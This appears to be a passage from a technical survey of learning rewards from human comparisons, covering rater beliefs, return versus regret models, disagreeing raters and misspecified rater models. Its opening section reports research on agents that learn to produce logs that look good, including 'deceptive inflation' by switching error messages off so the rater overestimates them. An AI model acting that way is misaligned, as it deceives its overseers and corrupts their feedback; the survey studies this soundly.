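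Suppose the agent can install a program normally or with error messages switched off. Both methods always succeed and leave identical logs. On reading such a log, the rater thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent installed the program normally. Skipping the installation leaves a different log and has a return of 0. With β = 1, these three return functions produce the same choices:

| Return of normal installation | Return with messages off | Expected return of the log | Rater prefers this log to a skipped installation | Best action |
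|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | 1 | 73% | Install normally |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% | Install either way |
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 73% | Switch messages off |

To describe this ambiguity in general, let G be the vector of all trajectories' returns, and let B be the matrix whose entry in row o and column t is the probability the rater assigns to trajectory t after observing o. In the example, the row for the successful log is (0.8, 0.2, 0) and the row for the skipped installation is (0, 0, 1). The product BG contains the return the rater expects given each observation, and the choice probabilities determine these expected returns up to a common additive constant.

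A change G' in the returns has no effect on the choices if BG' = 0. The changes with this property form a linear subspace, the kernel of B. In the example, it consists of all multiples of (−1, 4, 0), which is the step from each row of the table to the next. But returns can't change in arbitrary ways, because each return is a sum of rewards for individual states. Let Γ be the matrix that turns a reward function into its vector of returns, so that its image, im Γ, contains every vector of returns that some reward function can produce. Lang and colleagues define the ambiguity as

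ker B ∩ im Γ

They prove that a return function fits the choices if and only if it equals the true one plus a member of this subspace plus a constant. This holds even though the learner knows B and β exactly. Unlike potential shaping, adding a member of this subspace can change which policy is best, as the table shows.

The ambiguity disappears if the subspace contains only zero. Suppose the agent also works on a second computer, where the rater is less suspicious and puts the chance of a normal installation at 95%. The two kinds of installation have the same rewards on both computers. The log from the second computer then has an expected return of 1.75 under the first row of the table, 1 under the second and 0.25 under the third. The rater prefers it to a skipped installation on that computer 85%, 73% or 56% of the time, respectively, so the learner can tell the rows apart. If the reward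 for a normal installation falls by 1, the other reward must rise by 4 to keep the rater's preference probabilities the same on the first computer, but by 19 on the second, so no single change to the rewards preserves them on both.

Lang and colleagues give an example in which the ambiguity disappears. The agent can install a package quietly or fill the log with detail the user doesn't want. Some changes in the returns don't affect the rater's choices, but none of these changes is a sum of rewards for individual states.

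Inferring the returns still requires knowing what the rater believes. When there is no ambiguity, Lang and colleagues prove that sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. Suppose the first row is true and the learner assumes the rater is 90% confident on the second computer instead of 95%. It infers returns of 2.5 and −5 instead of 2 and −3, which leaves the best action unchanged. If it assumes 75%, it infers −2 and 13, and so switches the messages off. Lang and colleagues also doubt that people have beliefs about the entire state of a complex environment, and suggest modelling people's expectations about the features that matter for reward.

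A learner that ignores the rater's limited view treats the return the rater expects given the log as the actual return, and so trains the agent to produce logs that look good. Lang and colleagues prove that if each state always produces the same observation and no policy that looks best is actually optimal, a policy that looks best has at least one of two faults compared with an optimal one. In "deceptive inflation", the rater overestimates the agent's performance by more than under the optimal policy. In "overjustification", the agent gives up reward to keep the rater from underestimating it, for instance by filling the log with unwanted detail. In four simulated settings, a learner that ignored the rater's limited view never found the best policy. A learner that had a correct model of the rater's beliefs found it in three, although the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck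 because some ambiguity remained.

### What the rater expects to happen next

A rater can see everything in a clip and still be wrong about what would happen afterwards. In the model of Marklund and Van Roy, the rater adds an estimate of the future to the undiscounted rewards in the clip:

bootstrapped return = R(s₀, a₀) + … + R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + V(sₙ)

V(sₙ) is whatever the rater expects to gain from the end state onwards, and it may be wrong.

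Their main example is a robot looking for treasure on a grid, with a rater who wrongly believes that the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right. The same mistake is possible in a corridor of six cells with the goal in cell 6. Each step gives −1 and the robot stands in cell 2. One clip shows a step left to cell 1 and the other a step right to cell 3. With β = 1, the rater's choices are:

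| Rater's belief | Score of the step left | Score of the step right | Probability of preferring the step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corridor ends at cell 1 (true) | −1 − 5 = −6 | −1 − 3 = −4 | 12% |
| Cell 1 leads on to cell 6 (false) | −1 − 1 = −2 | −1 − 3 = −4 | 88% |

Suppose the rater holds the false belief. A learner that assumes the rater judges by return, and is given only this pair, infers that the step left has a reward 2 higher than the step right. A learner that assumes the rater judges by regret and knows the corridor infers that left is the correct direction and that there is a large reward at that end. Both learners attribute to the rater's goals a preference that came from a false belief about the corridor.

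If the learner allows for V, it can separate the reward from V. A still image of cell 3 has a score of V(3), and a clip of the robot stepping from cell 2 into cell 3 has a score of −1 + V(3). The difference is the reward for the step, so with β = 1 the rater prefers the clip to the still image 27% of the time, whatever they believe about the corridor. Comparing every transition with a still image of its end state determines all the rewards, and comparing the still images with each other determines V up to a constant. V also cancels between any other two clips that end in the same state, so the rater's preference between them depends only on the rewards in the clips.

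How much remains undetermined depends on the clips. If the rater sees only one-step clips and no still images, the learner could add any function Φ(s') to the rewards and subtract Φ from V without changing any score. Unlike potential shaping, this doesn't subtract Φ(s), so it can change the best policy. For example, the learner could add a reward of 100 for arriving in cell 1 and still fit the choices by assuming that the rater expects 100 less from there on. One-step clips therefore determine only the differences between rewards for transitions into the same state. If the clips have several lengths but each pair starts in the same state, the reward function is determined up to potential shaping. The remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the rater expects nothing after a terminal state.

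Marklund and Van Roy prove a general result for processes that never end. They assume that some reward function describes the rater's preferences between lotteries over infinite trajectories. They also assume that the rater imagines every clip continuing under the same policy and transition probabilities, and prefers the clip with the better imagined continuation. Finally, they assume that the long-run behaviour of this imagined future doesn't depend on where it starts. Then some pair of functions R and V reproduces the rater's preferences between clips, and in every such pair, R ranks the lotteries as the rater does, even if the rater's beliefs are false. The rater may make errors, as long as they choose the clip they prefer more than half the time.

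They tested this with two simulated raters who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them believed the robot could pass through the outer walls. The learner recovered the same reward function from both raters, and needed about 15,000 comparisons of short clips to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the rater's estimates of the future were larger, but comparing clips with the same end state reduced the slowdown.

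The method works because the rater's beliefs enter the score only through the end state. A rater who sees the robot bump into a wall and changes their mind about the corridor doesn't fit the model, and Marklund and Van Roy leave this case to later work. They also show that the method can fail if the rater judges by regret and holds false beliefs. In the corridor, such a rater thinks a step left from cell 1 leads to the goal, so they see no regret in it. A learner can fit these choices perfectly by setting R to the mistaken optimal advantages and V to 0. The step left from cell 1 then has a reward of 0, and the robot pushes against the wall forever. Comparisons can't in general separate the rater's goals from their biases, so the learner has to assume something about how false beliefs affect the choices.

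### Raters who disagree

Preference datasets usually combine the choices of many people, often without recording who made which choice. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives a simple example of how this can hide the raters' preferences. Half the raters have one set of scores for the options, and the other half have exactly the opposite scores. If a rater from one half picks an option over another with probability p, a rater from the other half picks it with probability 1 − p. The combined probability is 50% for every pair, as it would be if every rater were indifferent between the options.

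Opposed groups can also cancel out within a larger population. Suppose 60% of raters score x above y by 2 and the other 40% score y above x by 2. With β = 1, the combined probability of choosing x is 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.119 = 0.576. If 20% of raters score x above y by 2 and the other 80% are indifferent, the probability is 0.2 × 0.881 + 0.8 × 0.5, which is also 0.576. The two populations have the same combined probabilities for every other pair too, provided that the 40%'s scores are exactly opposite to the 60%'s. In general, replacing two opposed groups of equal size with another two such groups, or with indifferent raters, changes none of the combined probabilities.

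Asking raters for their favourite among three options can reveal the difference. Suppose half the raters give x, y and z the scores g, 0 and −g, and the other half give them −g, 0 and g. Each rater chooses an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its score.

| Population | Any pair | Favourite is x | Favourite is y | Favourite is z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, g = 0 | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
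| Mildly divided, g = 1 | 50% | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| Strongly divided, g = 2 | 50% | 44% | 12% | 44% |

Raters pick the compromise option y less often when the population is more divided. Chidambaram and colleagues combine their example with a theorem that Jeremy Fox and colleagues proved in 2012. The theorem implies that if each rater names only a favourite out of at least three options, without ranking the rest, the choices of unlimited raters determine the full distribution of rewards in the population. It assumes that each reward is a weighted sum of known features and that raters differ only in their weights. It also requires that errors follow the Boltzmann rule, extreme weights are rare enough, the features vary freely around zero, and the options a rater sees don't depend on that rater's weights.

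In a simulation with three types of rater, two of them exact opposites, Chidambaram and colleagues found a modest benefit from having each rater choose among three options instead of two. With one pairwise choice per rater, the best models for the two opposed types predicted their preferences with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy. With one three-way choice per rater, both figures rose to 58.4%. Models trained on data that identified each rater's type reached 76.0% and 77.3%, so most of the gap remained.

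Pairwise choices can identify groups of raters in many other cases. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that if there are exactly two groups of Boltzmann raters and at least five options, combined pairwise choices almost always determine both groups' scores and sizes. The exceptions, such as two groups with exactly opposite scores, have measure zero, so a randomly drawn population has probability zero of being one of them. Four options aren't enough because they form only six pairs, but there are seven unknowns: three gaps in score for each group and the share of raters in one group. Five options form ten pairs and have nine unknowns.

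The number of groups matters even with richer data. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) shows that complete rankings of five options can't always identify four groups. Fox's theorem avoids this limit because freely varying features provide, in effect, an unlimited number of different options.

Another solution is to record who made each choice. Chidambaram and colleagues note that enough varied pairwise choices from one rater determine that rater's weights, but the number needed grows with the number of features. Asking the same rater the same question twice also helps, as Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*. The table shows three explanations for an even split between two options:

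| Explanation | Two different raters disagree | The same rater disagrees with their earlier answer | Raters abstain if they can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater answers at random | 50% | 50% | Never |
| Half always pick x and half always pick y | 50% | 0% | Never |
| No rater has a preference, but all have to choose | 50% | 50% | Always |

Anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases. Asking the same rater a question again reveals stable disagreement, and letting raters abstain reveals missing preferences. The calculation assumes that a rater's first and second answers are related only through their stable preferences. A rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it would look more decided than they are.

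### What a single fitted reward represents

A learner that fits one reward function to the choices of people who disagree has to combine their preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. If the information is worth −1 to 80% of users and +20 to the other 20%, its average value is 3.2. But 80% of users choose a response without it, so the fitted reward favours leaving it out.

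With more than two options, the fitted reward doesn't always follow the majority either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare all pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores rank options by Borda count, which is an option's average probability of beating each of the others. At the best fit, the model predicts the correct average win rate for each option, because otherwise changing that option's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted average win rate, so the scores rank the options in the same order as their actual average win rates. Their proof also covers scores fitted with a penalty on large values.

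In the next example, each rater always picks the option that is worth more to them:

| Option | Reward for 60% of raters | Reward for 40% of raters | Average reward | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60% | −0.31 |
| y | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% | 0 |
| z | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% | −1.55 |

Option x has the highest average reward and beats each of the others 60% to 40%. But y has the highest fitted score because it beats z every time. The fitted model predicts that 58% of raters prefer y to x, although only 40% do. Without the comparisons involving z, x would have come first, so adding an option that every rater likes less than y can put y ahead of x.

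As in an election, raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% claimed to prefer z to y, the win rates would become 60% for x, 40% for y and 50% for z, and x would come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that influences the choices but that the learner can't see "hidden context". It includes the rater's identity, a single rater's mood, and which of two criteria a rater was applying. They prove that if the hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every option, and that distribution meets a mild condition, then the fitted reward ranks options by their average reward. In the grant example, the information matters far more to some users than to others, so the assumption about the noise fails.

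Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no other method of analysing the same comparisons can always recover the order of the average rewards. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) likewise concludes that the average reward can't be determined from anonymous preferences. If the information about the grant were worth 2 instead of 20 to low-income students, its average value would be −0.4 and leaving it out would be the better policy, but every user would make the same choice as before.

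## Which model do people follow, and can comparisons alone show it?

Knowing whether people judge by return, regret or something else would help, but we can't determine this from their choices alone, however many we collect.

### Two raters with the same choices

Knox and colleagues (2023) write both models as one formula, in which the rater sums a function g over a clip's transitions. The formula describes a return rater when g is the reward function R and a regret rater when g is the optimal advantage A*.

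A regret rater with reward function R therefore makes exactly the same choices as a return rater whose reward function is the optimal advantage of R. In the corridor with −1 per step and no discounting, for example, a regret rater chooses like a return rater whose reward is −2 for each step away from the goal and 0 for each step towards it. So comparisons alone can never rule out the return model in favour of the regret model.

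The substitution doesn't always work in the other direction. An optimal advantage depends only on the state and the action, and its largest value in every state is 0. If a return rater's reward function happens to have both properties, the optimal value is 0 everywhere and the reward function is its own optimal advantage. That rater could equally well be a regret rater. If the reward function lacks one of the properties, the choices can give the return rater away:

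- In the gamble, a return rater prefers winning to losing, while every regret rater is indifferent.
- In the muddy corridor, suppose that the reward for a step depends on the cell it leaves. A return rater then prefers any step from a dry cell to any step from a muddy one. No regret rater does, because the best step from a muddy cell has a regret of 0, just like the best step from a dry cell.

Comparisons can therefore refute the regret model, but the return model can explain anything the regret model can. Some datasets can't refute either model. If nothing is random and each pair shows two single actions in the same state, subtracting the best available reward in each state from a return rater's reward function turns that function into an optimal advantage without changing any choices.

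A researcher could break the tie by restricting the reward function. If rewards in the corridor may depend only on the ground underfoot, a return rater can't favour steps towards the goal, so the regret model fits the choices better. But this conclusion depends on the restriction, and the choices don't support it. One could defend the restriction on grounds of simplicity, since "−1 per step" is a shorter description than a list of the right direction in every cell.

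### Can simplicity separate goals from planning?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied a more general version of this problem. Their learner knows the environment and the person's entire policy, so it has nothing left to observe. It doesn't know the person's reward function or their planner, which can be any function from reward functions to policies, however irrational. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's behaviour if the planner maps that reward function to the person's policy.

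The first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed policy. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. For any policy the learner follows, there is a reward function under which the policy's loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

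Results of this kind usually disappear if one prefers simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function, and find three absurd pairs that are close to the simplest:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner outputs the policy regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
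- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing exactly what they do, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A short addition turns a program for any compatible pair of reward function and planner into a program for the policy, and another short addition turns that into a program for any of these three pairs. So none of the three needs a much longer program than the simplest compatible pair does. Reversing the signs of both the reward function and the planner also adds very little length, so simplicity hardly helps to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

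In comparisons, a rater model plays the role of a planner, since it turns a reward function into choices. Reversing the signs means replacing R with −R and assuming a rater who usually picks the worse clip. Treating A* as a reward function resembles the second absurd pair, because it moves the foresight from the rater into the reward. But the return and regret models are both reasonable, so the problem doesn't depend on contrived planners.

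Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is much more complex than these absurd pairs. It would have to specify every bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures and even with the order of questions. This is the weakest part of their case, because human behaviour is complicated too, so a complicated account can still be the shortest one. The shortest program that reproduces the behaviour may well include something like the person's goals and biases. Even then, the sign-reversed account would be only slightly longer, and a different programming language could make it the shorter one.

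Another reply is that a few added assumptions may be enough. For example, assuming that people usually choose what is better for them removes the sign-reversed pair. The follow-up essay *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning* guesses that only a few are needed, though perhaps more than some optimists believe. People also infer each other's wishes all the time. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* concedes that this makes the theorem look highly theoretical, but argues that the theorem matters in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this ability to shared assumptions about what counts as rational, which people can't have learned from observation alone.

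A person's irrationality can help a learner infer their reward function if the learner knows about the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person stands near a hole, with a large reward in one direction and a small one in the other. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, but an overly optimistic one heads for the larger reward and so reveals which it is. Boltzmann errors help a learner in a similar way.

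The theorem depends on both the reward function and the planner being unknown. If researchers choose the reward function and teach it to people, they can study the planner separately. But they then have to assume that people judge by a reward function they were taught the same way they judge by their own preferences.

### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game with rewards stated as sums of money. A van moves around a 10-by-10 grid, where each step costs $1 on white road and $2 on brick. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50, and either one ends the episode. Some cells contain a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that costs $1. The subjects read instructions and drove the van before judging 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. For each pair, they could pick a clip, call the two the same or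 answer "can't tell". After exclusions, the dataset contained 1,812 choices from 50 subjects.

Knox and colleagues then calculated how well each model predicted these choices, using the rewards they had taught the subjects. Their measure, cross-entropy, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model assigns to the subject's answer. Each model had one adjustable number, which scaled the rewards as β does. They fitted this number on part of the data and tested the model on the rest.

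| Model | Cross-entropy (lower is better) | Equivalent probability of the subject's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tossing a coin | 0.69 | 50% |
| Return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model predicts people's choices better than the return model does, but neither predicts individual choices well. Some of the remaining error may come from the game, which Knox and colleagues designed so that bad driving is easy to spot and the best route is hard to work out.

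A second test doesn't depend on the Boltzmann formula. Knox and colleagues looked at pairs with the same difference in return, either −1 or −2, and found that the optimal values of the clips' first and last states, which a return rater ignores, still affected the choices. The rank correlations were about 0.3, and subjects tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more.

This is good evidence against the pure return model in this game, but weaker evidence for regret in particular, because any model in which raters consider what happens after the clip predicts a similar effect. *SP3O* cites the same finding in support of its own model, in which the rater predicts how the current policy will continue. The experiment also cannot show whether people give credit for luck, because each of the van's moves always has the same result.

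The comparison also assumes that subjects used only the taught rewards. Suppose some subjects judged by return but disliked seeing the van double back, regardless of the money. That dislike would be part of their own reward function, but it would make their choices look more like choices based on regret. Knox and colleagues tested whether subjects understood the game and removed those who scored poorly or preferred hitting a sheep. These checks show that the remaining subjects knew the rewards, but they don't rule out that other things also mattered to them.

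They also discarded the "can't tell" answers. If subjects gave this answer mainly when the best route was unclear, the remaining choices would favour the regret model. The effect was probably small, because in later experiments with similar games at most 27 of the 500 answers in a group were "can't tell". All the human choices came from a single map, which is a more serious limitation because people might find it much harder to see where a clip leads on other maps.

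### Can researchers change how people judge?

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, Bradley Knox and colleagues tried to get people to follow a chosen model more closely. They again taught every subject the rewards and compared each intervention with a control group.

In the first experiment, the researchers displayed each clip's return or regret next to it without telling subjects to use the number. In the second, they taught subjects to calculate either return or regret, let them practise with feedback and then asked which clip scored higher on it. In the third, they repeated this training but tested subjects on a new game with a spaceship and different rewards. In the fourth, they changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or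 "Which path reflects better decision-making?".

The table shows the percentage of choices that matched those of an error-free rater. In each cell, the first figure is for the control group and the second is for the group that the researchers tried to move towards that model.

| Intervention | Subjects per group | Match with return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 39 (return), 43 (regret), 42 (control) | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
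| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

All four control groups matched regret better than return, which supports the earlier result. Displaying the quantities had a large effect, but nobody could do this in practice, because calculating them requires the true reward function, which the learner is trying to find. The training results show that people can apply a rule when asked to, but not how they would judge otherwise. Rewording the question moved people towards return but had no clear effect on how well their choices matched regret. The paper's summary table lists a small rise in the match with regret, but the detailed figures show a small fall.

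Return training carried over to the new game, but regret training didn't, and the researchers suspect fatigue was the reason. On a seven-point scale, subjects trained on regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for those trained on return. They rated their skill at judging the quantity at 4.6, compared with 6.0. Yet they agreed more with the rule they had learned, at 6.6 compared with 4.8. People may find regret the better standard and still struggle to calculate it. The researchers also suggest that untrained subjects already followed regret closely, which left less room for improvement. This explanation is less convincing because the control group matched regret only 72.9% of the time, and return training brought another group to 86.3%.

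The fifth experiment, with ten subjects per group, used the version of the game with tunnels, where regret and change in expected return can differ. The control group's choices matched change in expected return 67.8% of the time and regret 65.9% of the time, which is too close to show whether people give credit for luck. Asking about decision-making lowered the match with regret to 61.2%, but this change was not statistically significant. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to favour change in expected return. It raised the match with that model only slightly, to 69.4%, and by cross-entropy it moved choices significantly towards regret.

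Several features of these experiments call for caution:

- The researchers removed 19 of 49 subjects from the first training experiment for poor understanding or inattention: 9 of 19 in the control group, 9 of 19 in the return group and 1 of 11 in the regret group. The remaining groups may therefore differ in more than their training. They removed 33 of 60 subjects from the first rewording experiment.
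- The significance tests compare individual choices, but in most of the experiments these came from only nine or ten people per group. Choices by the same person are unlikely to be independent.
- In the training and rewording experiments, both clips in a pair started in the same state, so the value of that state cancelled out. These experiments can't show whether people allow for how good or bad the starting position was.

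The experiment that displayed the quantities did use different starting states, and its control group's choices matched regret only 55.9% of the time. Perhaps people judge where a clip ends better than where it began. But that experiment also used a different question and a different selection of clips, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### What raters expect of the agent

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that raters judge actions against what they think the agent can do, rather than against the best possible behavior. In their model, the rater imagines the agent following a policy π and adds up A^π(s, a), the expected gain or loss from taking action a in state s and then following π, instead of following π from the start.

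In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A regret rater prefers the clip of the cliff road, since a perfect driver would arrive sooner. A rater who expects the car to drive badly prefers the clip of the safer road. In a human study, Dandekar and colleagues found that people's beliefs about the agent significantly affected their choices, and that priming people with different beliefs changed those choices. These results count against the assumption that people always imagine perfect play, but they fit the finding that people consider what happens after a clip.

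Comparisons alone can't rule out the return model in favour of this one either, because a return rater with A^π as the reward function would make the same choices. They can sometimes rule out the regret model, because this rater prefers some optimal actions to others, while a regret rater is indifferent between them. The best action has a positive A^π where the imagined agent would choose a worse one, since it improves on what the rater expects, and an A^π of 0 where the agent would already choose well.

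Other recent work adds little direct evidence. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a robotics study in which five volunteers saw each clip's return on screen as a guide for close calls. For one kind of pair, most still preferred the clip with the lower return, which the paper attributes to high-scoring movements that looked clumsy or indirect. Their choices could reflect regret or a dislike of clumsy movement. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates raters who judge by change in expected return, because regret took too much computation, and relies on the delivery experiment to justify this choice. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge unfinished behaviour by its likely continuation and by what could have happened instead. It also notes that expecting a bad continuation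 can reverse the preference, which fits a model based on beliefs better than one based on perfect play.

Two papers from 2026 question whether raters have stable preferences. In experiments for *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to notice that the researchers had swapped their choices. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often make up an answer on the spot, especially about values. They found that removing the least consistent annotators from existing data changed, for 18.6% of prompts, the majority's verdict on whether a response was harmful. These findings make it less safe to assume that people judge their own values as they judge dollars in a game. They don't directly undermine the delivery experiment, because its subjects had learned definite rewards.

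## What is learned when the wrong model of the rater is assumed?

Most methods that learn from comparisons assume that the rater judges by return. If people judge by something closer to regret, as the delivery experiment suggests, these methods may fit the choices well but infer the wrong reward function from them.

### Regret-based choices fitted as return

Knox and colleagues studied a learner that makes this mistake. With enough comparisons, it recovers the optimal advantage A*, apart from whatever the comparisons can't determine. It then plans with A* as if it were the reward.

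If the learner estimates the optimal advantage function A* exactly and uses it as the reward, it still finds the optimal policies, because this is equivalent to shaping the true reward with the potential V*. Knox and colleagues prove a more general result that also covers inexact estimates of A*, as long as the estimate's largest value in every state is 0. No policy can then have a positive return, and an agent that always picks an action with reward 0 has a return of 0. The optimal value is therefore 0 in every state, and the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward.

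Using A* as the reward can even speed up learning. Knox and colleagues trained agents by trial and error in 100 grid worlds. The agents learned faster from an estimate of A*, fitted to 100,000 error-free regret comparisons, than from the true reward, and fastest from the exact A*. But someone who recognized the estimate as A* wouldn't need this training, because the agent could take the action with the highest estimated A* in each state.

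### When should the agent stop?

In practice the largest estimated value in a state is rarely exactly 0. One reason is the constant shift, which comparisons between clips of equal length can't detect. In the corridor with −1 per step and no discounting, A* is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. The comparisons show that the two differ by 2 but not where the level lies. Suppose the learner sets the average value in its clips to 0, as Christiano and colleagues did. The result depends on how many steps in the clips lead away from the goal:

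| Share of steps leading away | Step towards the goal | Step away | One step each way | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | Walks straight to the goal |
| 50% | +1 | −1 | 0 | Reaches the goal, by any route |
| 75% | +1.5 | −0.5 | +1 | Walks back and forth forever |

A greedy agent would walk straight to the goal in all three cases.

Estimates of A* that are too low can also do harm. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for each step on patrol and can end the episode by entering a dock, which gives a reward of 0. With γ = 0.9, V* is 10, so A* is 0 for patrolling and −10 for docking. If the learner estimates both advantages 2 too low and uses them as rewards, patrolling forever has a return of −20 and docking has a return of −12, so the robot docks.

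With limited data, the error also differs from state to state. To predict its effect, Knox and colleagues looked at loops, which are segments that start and end in the same state. If some loop has a positive total under the estimate, an agent that doesn't discount can repeat it for unlimited reward, so it never ends the episode. If every loop has a negative total, an agent that continues forever accumulates unlimited negative reward, so it always ends the episode. Planning with the estimate should therefore do worse than acting greedily when some loop is positive but ending the episode is better, or when every loop is negative but continuing is better.

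Knox and colleagues checked this in 90 grid worlds of three to ten cells each. The best policy was to finish in 60 of them and to carry on forever in the other 30. In each world they fitted A* to 10, 100 or 1,000 simulated regret comparisons, with clips of one or two steps and with or without errors, which made 1,080 runs. Planning and acting greedily performed differently in only 75 runs. The best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of these, and both methods were near-optimal in the other two.

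The 73 correct predictions are weaker evidence than they look, because the hypothesis came from a detailed analysis of 90 small grid worlds, apparently the same ones used to test it. The argument about loops is simple enough to be convincing without those predictions. But a designer can't use it to predict which way an agent will err, because nobody has worked out what determines the sign of the best loop's total.

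Subtracting the largest estimated value in each state from all the values in that state removes the problem. When Knox and colleagues did this in the 90 worlds, planning and acting greedily performed identically, as their theorem implies. They don't recommend this subtraction, because it is safe only if the choices really reflect regret.

They prefer to include clips that run past the end of an episode, with the reward for waiting there fixed at 0. In the corridor, a regret rater is indifferent between a clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of one step into the goal followed by waiting, since neither contains a mistake. If a step towards the goal is worth c, the first clip is worth 2c and the second c, so the learner has to set c to 0 to make them equal. In 30 larger grid worlds, such clips moved the largest value in each state closer to 0, especially with more data, but not all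 the way. According to the paper's text, planning did poorly without these clips, while acting greedily hardly depended on them. A figure caption attributes the improvement to the greedy agents instead, which is probably a slip because it contradicts both the text and the theory.

A learner can do better with the wrong model of the rater than with the right one, even on human data. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports that learners that assumed return often failed on choices from people trained to judge by return, but found good reward functions from people trained to judge by regret. The failures plausibly occurred because the clips came from random actions and too few ended early to determine the level of the reward. The paper suggests that the successful learners had recovered A*, but doesn't test this. That explanation is incomplete, because the learner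 could fit only a weighted sum of the game's features, such as coins and sheep. No such sum can make a step along an empty road worth more in one direction than in the other, whereas A* can.

### Return-based choices fitted as regret

Researchers have paid less attention to the opposite mistake of assuming that a rater judged by advantage when they judged by return. Knox and colleagues warn that subtracting the largest value in each state can change the best policy in this case. In the earlier example, the short route gives a single reward of 3 and the long route gives a reward of 2 twice. A return rater's choices between single steps show that the first step of the long route is worth 1 less than the short route. A learner that treats this difference as a difference in advantage sends the agent down the short route, although the long one is better without discounting.

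The regret model can fit a return rater's choices perfectly and still be wrong. In the corridor with −1 per step, a return rater is indifferent between all clips of equal length that stay within the episode. Fitting the regret model to this indifference gives a reward under which every action is optimal in every state, so the agent has no reason to walk to the goal. These choices would not reveal the mistake, but comparisons with clips that run past the end of the episode would, because a return rater prefers waiting after the end to walking, even when the walking leads straight to the goal.

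Assuming the wrong model is harmless if the rater compares complete trajectories from the same starting state and nothing is random, since return and regret then lead to the same choices. For shorter clips, there is little evidence from human choices about the effect of this mistake. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* fits both models to the choices of every group of raters, but plots the results for this mismatch without discussing them.

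### The closest fit

When no reward function reproduces the choices under the assumed model, the learner settles for the best available fit. Pukdee and colleagues show what this means for the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the rater picks the first option of a pair with probability ω and the model predicts p. The usual measure of fit, averaged over unlimited choices, is a constant plus

ω ln(ω/p) + (1 − ω) ln((1 − ω)/(1 − p))

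for each pair, weighted by how often the pair appears in the data. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is 0 when p equals ω and positive otherwise. Fitting therefore finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, and pairs that the rater compares often count for more.

Suppose a rater compares three routes by speed, comfort and scenery, and prefers whichever wins on two of the three. Route i is fastest, then j, then k. Route j is the most comfortable, then k, then i. Route k has the best scenery, then i, then j. So the rater prefers i to j, j to k and k to i. If the rater picks the preferred route 75% of the time, the odds in each comparison are 3 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of i over j, j over k and k over i must multiply to 1. Here they multiply to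 27, so no set of scores for the routes can reproduce the rater's choice probabilities.

| | i over j | j over k | k over i | Order of the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rater's choices | 75% | 75% | 75% | |
| Fit, all pairs equally common | 50% | 50% | 50% | Three-way tie |
| Fit, k–i a tenth as common as the others | 69% | 69% | 17% | i, j, k |
| Fit, i–j a tenth as common | 17% | 69% | 69% | j, k, i |
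| Fit, j–k a tenth as common | 69% | 17% | 69% | k, i, j |

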